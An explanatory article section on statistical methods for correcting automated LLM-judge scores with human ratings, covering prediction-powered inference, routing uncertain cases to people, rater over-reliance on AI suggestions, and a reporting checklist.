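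Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

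Both models are small and old, and few evaluators would knowingly use a judge with a quality of 0.09. But an evaluator can't know the judge's quality on a new agent until people have labelled some of that agent's work. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for every system, along with the difference between systems. Comparisons can still mislead when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in the judge's quality could have been due to chance. Yet the estimate using shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

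### Correcting the average with a random sample

In prediction-powered inference, the evaluator takes the judge's average rating on all the outputs and adds the average difference (human rating minus judge rating) on a random subset that people have also rated. The method doesn't require the judge's error rates.

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 2,000 reports. The evaluator draws another 200 at random from the same batch, and both a consultant and the judge rate them. The judge passes 120 (60%) and the consultant passes 102 (51%), a difference of 9 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 62% gives an estimated pass rate of 53%.

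Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. Write p for the judge's pass rate, n for the number of reports that only the judge scored, m for the number that the consultant also rated, d for the average difference, and D for the share of reports on which the two disagree. The standard error is then

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (D − d²)/m ].

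If the judge and the consultant disagree on 15% of reports, the standard error is 0.029, compared with 0.035 for the consultant's 200 ratings alone. The consultant would have to rate about 300 reports to get the same precision without the judge. If they disagree on 25%, the standard error is 0.036, and the evaluator gains nothing from using the judge. The judge's errors in the two directions largely cancel in the average difference, but they cancel less reliably in a sample of 200, which adds noise to the estimate.

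Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, guard against this with a tuned version, which gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the 2,000 − judge's average on the 200).

The judge passed 62% of the 2,000 reports but only 60% of the 200, which suggests that the consultant happened to get slightly weaker reports than average. With λ = 1, the evaluator adds the full two points to the consultant's 51%, which gives the simple estimate of 53% again. With λ = 0, she ignores the judge. She can calculate the best λ from the 200 reports that both the consultant and the judge have rated. It is about 0.66 if the two disagree on 15% of reports and 0.47 if they disagree on 25%.

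The next table applies all the methods to these reports. The error-rate formula uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the same 200.

| Method | Estimate at 15% disagreement | Standard error | Estimate at 25% disagreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 51% | 0.035 | 51% | 0.035 |
| Error-rate formula | 54% | 0.037 | 55% | 0.063 |
| Simple prediction-powered estimate | 53% | 0.029 | 53% | 0.036 |
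| Tuned estimate | 52% | 0.026 | 52% | 0.031 |

The tuned estimate is the most precise in both cases, which fits the theory. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the simple estimate is more precise than the error-rate formula, and that no method is more precise than the tuned estimate for pass/fail verdicts under their assumptions. The tuned estimate also did best in Fiedler's biology comparison, where it correctly put Gemma ahead. However, it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 excluded the true lead of 4.8.

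#### How much human time a judge saves

When the judge has scored far more outputs than people have, the tuned version reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ is about 0.7 at 15% disagreement, so the number needed falls by nearly half.

Many automated judges would save far fewer human ratings. GDPval's grader had an estimated kappa of 0.29 with a single expert. If kappa is close to the correlation, as it is when the grader and the expert favour the model equally often, the grader would save about 8% of the ratings. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of chatbot comparisons, which is probably too low for the simple estimate to help. The paper describes a classifier trained to predict, from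 the prompt and the two responses, whether the judge and the human will agree. An evaluator could then use the judge only where they are likely to agree.

Tuning is also unreliable with very few ratings, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from them. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for one version of the method. With m human ratings, the judge helps only if its correlation with people exceeds 1/√(m/2 − 2). This threshold is 0.10 for 200 ratings, 0.35 for 20 and 0.58 for 10.

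#### What the sample has to be

The evaluator has to choose the reports for human rating at random from the batch she wants to measure. An old sample can mislead her even if the judge hasn't changed. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 passed 60% of the reports when half were good, which was 10 points too high. If 80% of the next batch are good, the judge passes 78% of the batch. Subtracting the old 10 points gives 68%, but the error-rate formula gives the correct 80%.

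Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same. Those rates may hold steady for the same agent from one month to the next. With a new agent, both the share of good outputs and the judge's error rates can change, so it is safer to have people rate a fresh random sample.

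These methods all estimate how many reports the consultant would approve if she rated every one, so they don't correct her mistakes. If she overlooks a wrong market size, the corrected figure includes that mistake.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Random sampling corrects an average but leaves most individual verdicts unchecked. If the bicycle maker has to decide which reports to use, the consultant's time may be better spent on the reports the judge is unsure about.

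In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this approach at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The majority judgment was its verdict, and the size of the majority was its confidence. Several crowd workers also judged each sentence, and the researchers used the workers' majority verdict for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less.

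| Who decided | Correct verdicts on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowd workers deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers who saw the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| The same without that help, in a later round with more practised workers | 90.3% |

Routing helped because the workers did better than the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences (71.3% against 60.5%), although they did worse overall. If the researchers had sent 280 random sentences to the workers instead, accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%. The gain of 1.6 points may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing how each candidate threshold performed on the same sentences.

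The main weakness of routing is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, and about 125 of them were on the 1,638 sentences it did not send to a person. An AI fact-checker that is always confidently wrong about one kind of claim would never send those claims to a person.

An evaluator also can't treat the routed cases as a random sample. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences but only 12.3% of the whole set, so treating them as one would overestimate its error rate by a factor of about three. Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results don't influence which outputs people rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents one of the newer methods that allow this influence, for ranking models from pairwise comparisons.

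A simpler solution is to sample from both groups. Suppose the judge is unsure about 300 of the 2,200 bicycle reports and confident about the other 1,900. The consultant rates a random sample from each group, and the evaluator corrects the judge's average for each group using the average difference between the consultant's and the judge's ratings in that group's sample. She then averages the two results, weighting each by its group's size. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), letting λ differ between groups can make the estimate more precise.

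Concentrating human ratings on the uncertain reports does little to improve the estimate of the overall average. If the judge and the consultant disagree on 35% of the uncertain reports and 12% of the others, the best way to divide 200 ratings is roughly 40 for the uncertain reports and 160 for the others. This lowers the standard error by only a few percent compared with a plain random sample, because most reports, and most disagreements, are among those the judge is confident about. Rating more of the uncertain reports is worthwhile when someone will act on individual verdicts.

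### Showing raters the judge's work

Evaluators might hope to get more ratings for the same money by having people review the judge's verdicts instead of rating from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers, who labelled quotations from community discussions with themes such as "vaccine hesitancy". In the main experiment, some workers saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

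Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident with suggestions and mostly accepted them. The majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

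Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to evaluate GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Some of the changes in the labels may have been improvements, since the themes are open to interpretation and crowd workers can miss things. But labels made after seeing a model's answers can't be used as an independent test of that model.

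The same effect would bias a prediction-powered estimate. Suppose that the consultant sees each of the judge's verdicts and adopts it in two-thirds of the cases in which she would have disagreed, at the same rate in both directions. The average difference shrinks from −0.09 to −0.03, and disagreement falls from 15% to 5%. The simple estimate rises from the 53% that her independent ratings would give to 59%, but it looks more precise because its standard error falls from 0.029 to 0.019.

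#### Evidence, verdicts and critiques

Less suggestive help, such as evidence without the AI's verdict, can work better. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Workers who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for workers without help, a statistically significant gain. They did better than unaided workers when the AI's hidden verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong.

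Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, so they had no significant gain overall. Showing workers two opposing AI arguments avoided this over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy.

In the later round, unaided workers had improved, and showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made workers significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the workers had also slowed down, from 25 ratings an hour in the first round to an average of 13 across conditions in the last. The two-point gain from assisted routing in the table may also be partly due to practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round than the unaided ones.

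Results for AI critiques, which point out possible flaws in an output, are mixed too. Jain and colleagues cite a study by McAleese and colleagues in which CriticGPT, a model that writes such critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A critique could still help a consultant find the sentence where a report uses the wrong market size, as long as she checks the source herself.

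The safest procedure is for the consultant to record her own verdict before she sees any AI output, then read the critique and revise. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. The evaluator should use the first verdicts to correct the judge's average. If a test shows that revising makes the verdicts more accurate, the revised ones are better for deciding which reports to send.

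### What a report must state

A statistical correction can't repair faulty data. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a judge that picked the factual answer over an invented one 96% of the time in English but only 64% of the time in Turkish. The gap appeared in a sample of 50 and persisted in a sample of 500 and in a controlled experiment. A length limit had caused it by cutting many of the invented Turkish answers down to a few words, and the gap disappeared once the limit was fixed. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating anything.

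The list below draws on Fiedler's proposed reporting checklist for automated judging and adds what a reader needs to know about the people involved.

- **The quantity:** what the figure estimates, such as the share of one agent's reports that a consultant would approve, with the judge's uncorrected figure beside it.
- **The judge:** the model version, the prompt and the settings.
- **The sample:** how many outputs of each system the judge scored and people rated, and how the evaluator chose the rated ones, including the chance of selection if it varied.
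- **The counts:** for each system, how many of the rated outputs both passed, only the judge passed, only the human passed, and neither passed.
- **The correction:** the method, the value of λ if there is one, and whether the evaluator used one system's error rates for another. For a comparison, this includes the difference in the judge's quality between the systems, with its interval.
- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval and what it covers, such as the choice of tasks, the small number of human ratings and repeated runs of the judge.
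- **The routing:** the rule for sending cases to people, when the evaluator chose it, and the error rate in a random sample of the cases that stayed with the judge.
- **The assistance:** what AI output the raters saw, and whether they saw it before or after giving a verdict.
- **The reading:** how many raw outputs someone read in each condition, and what faults they found.

The counts take up one line but let a reader check most of the rest. They are 96, 24, 6 and 74 for the 200 bicycle reports with 15% disagreement. With these and the judge's 62% on the other 2,000 reports, a reader can calculate the judge's sensitivity (0.94) and specificity (0.76) and reproduce every estimate in the table of methods. If two methods lead to different conclusions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable result.
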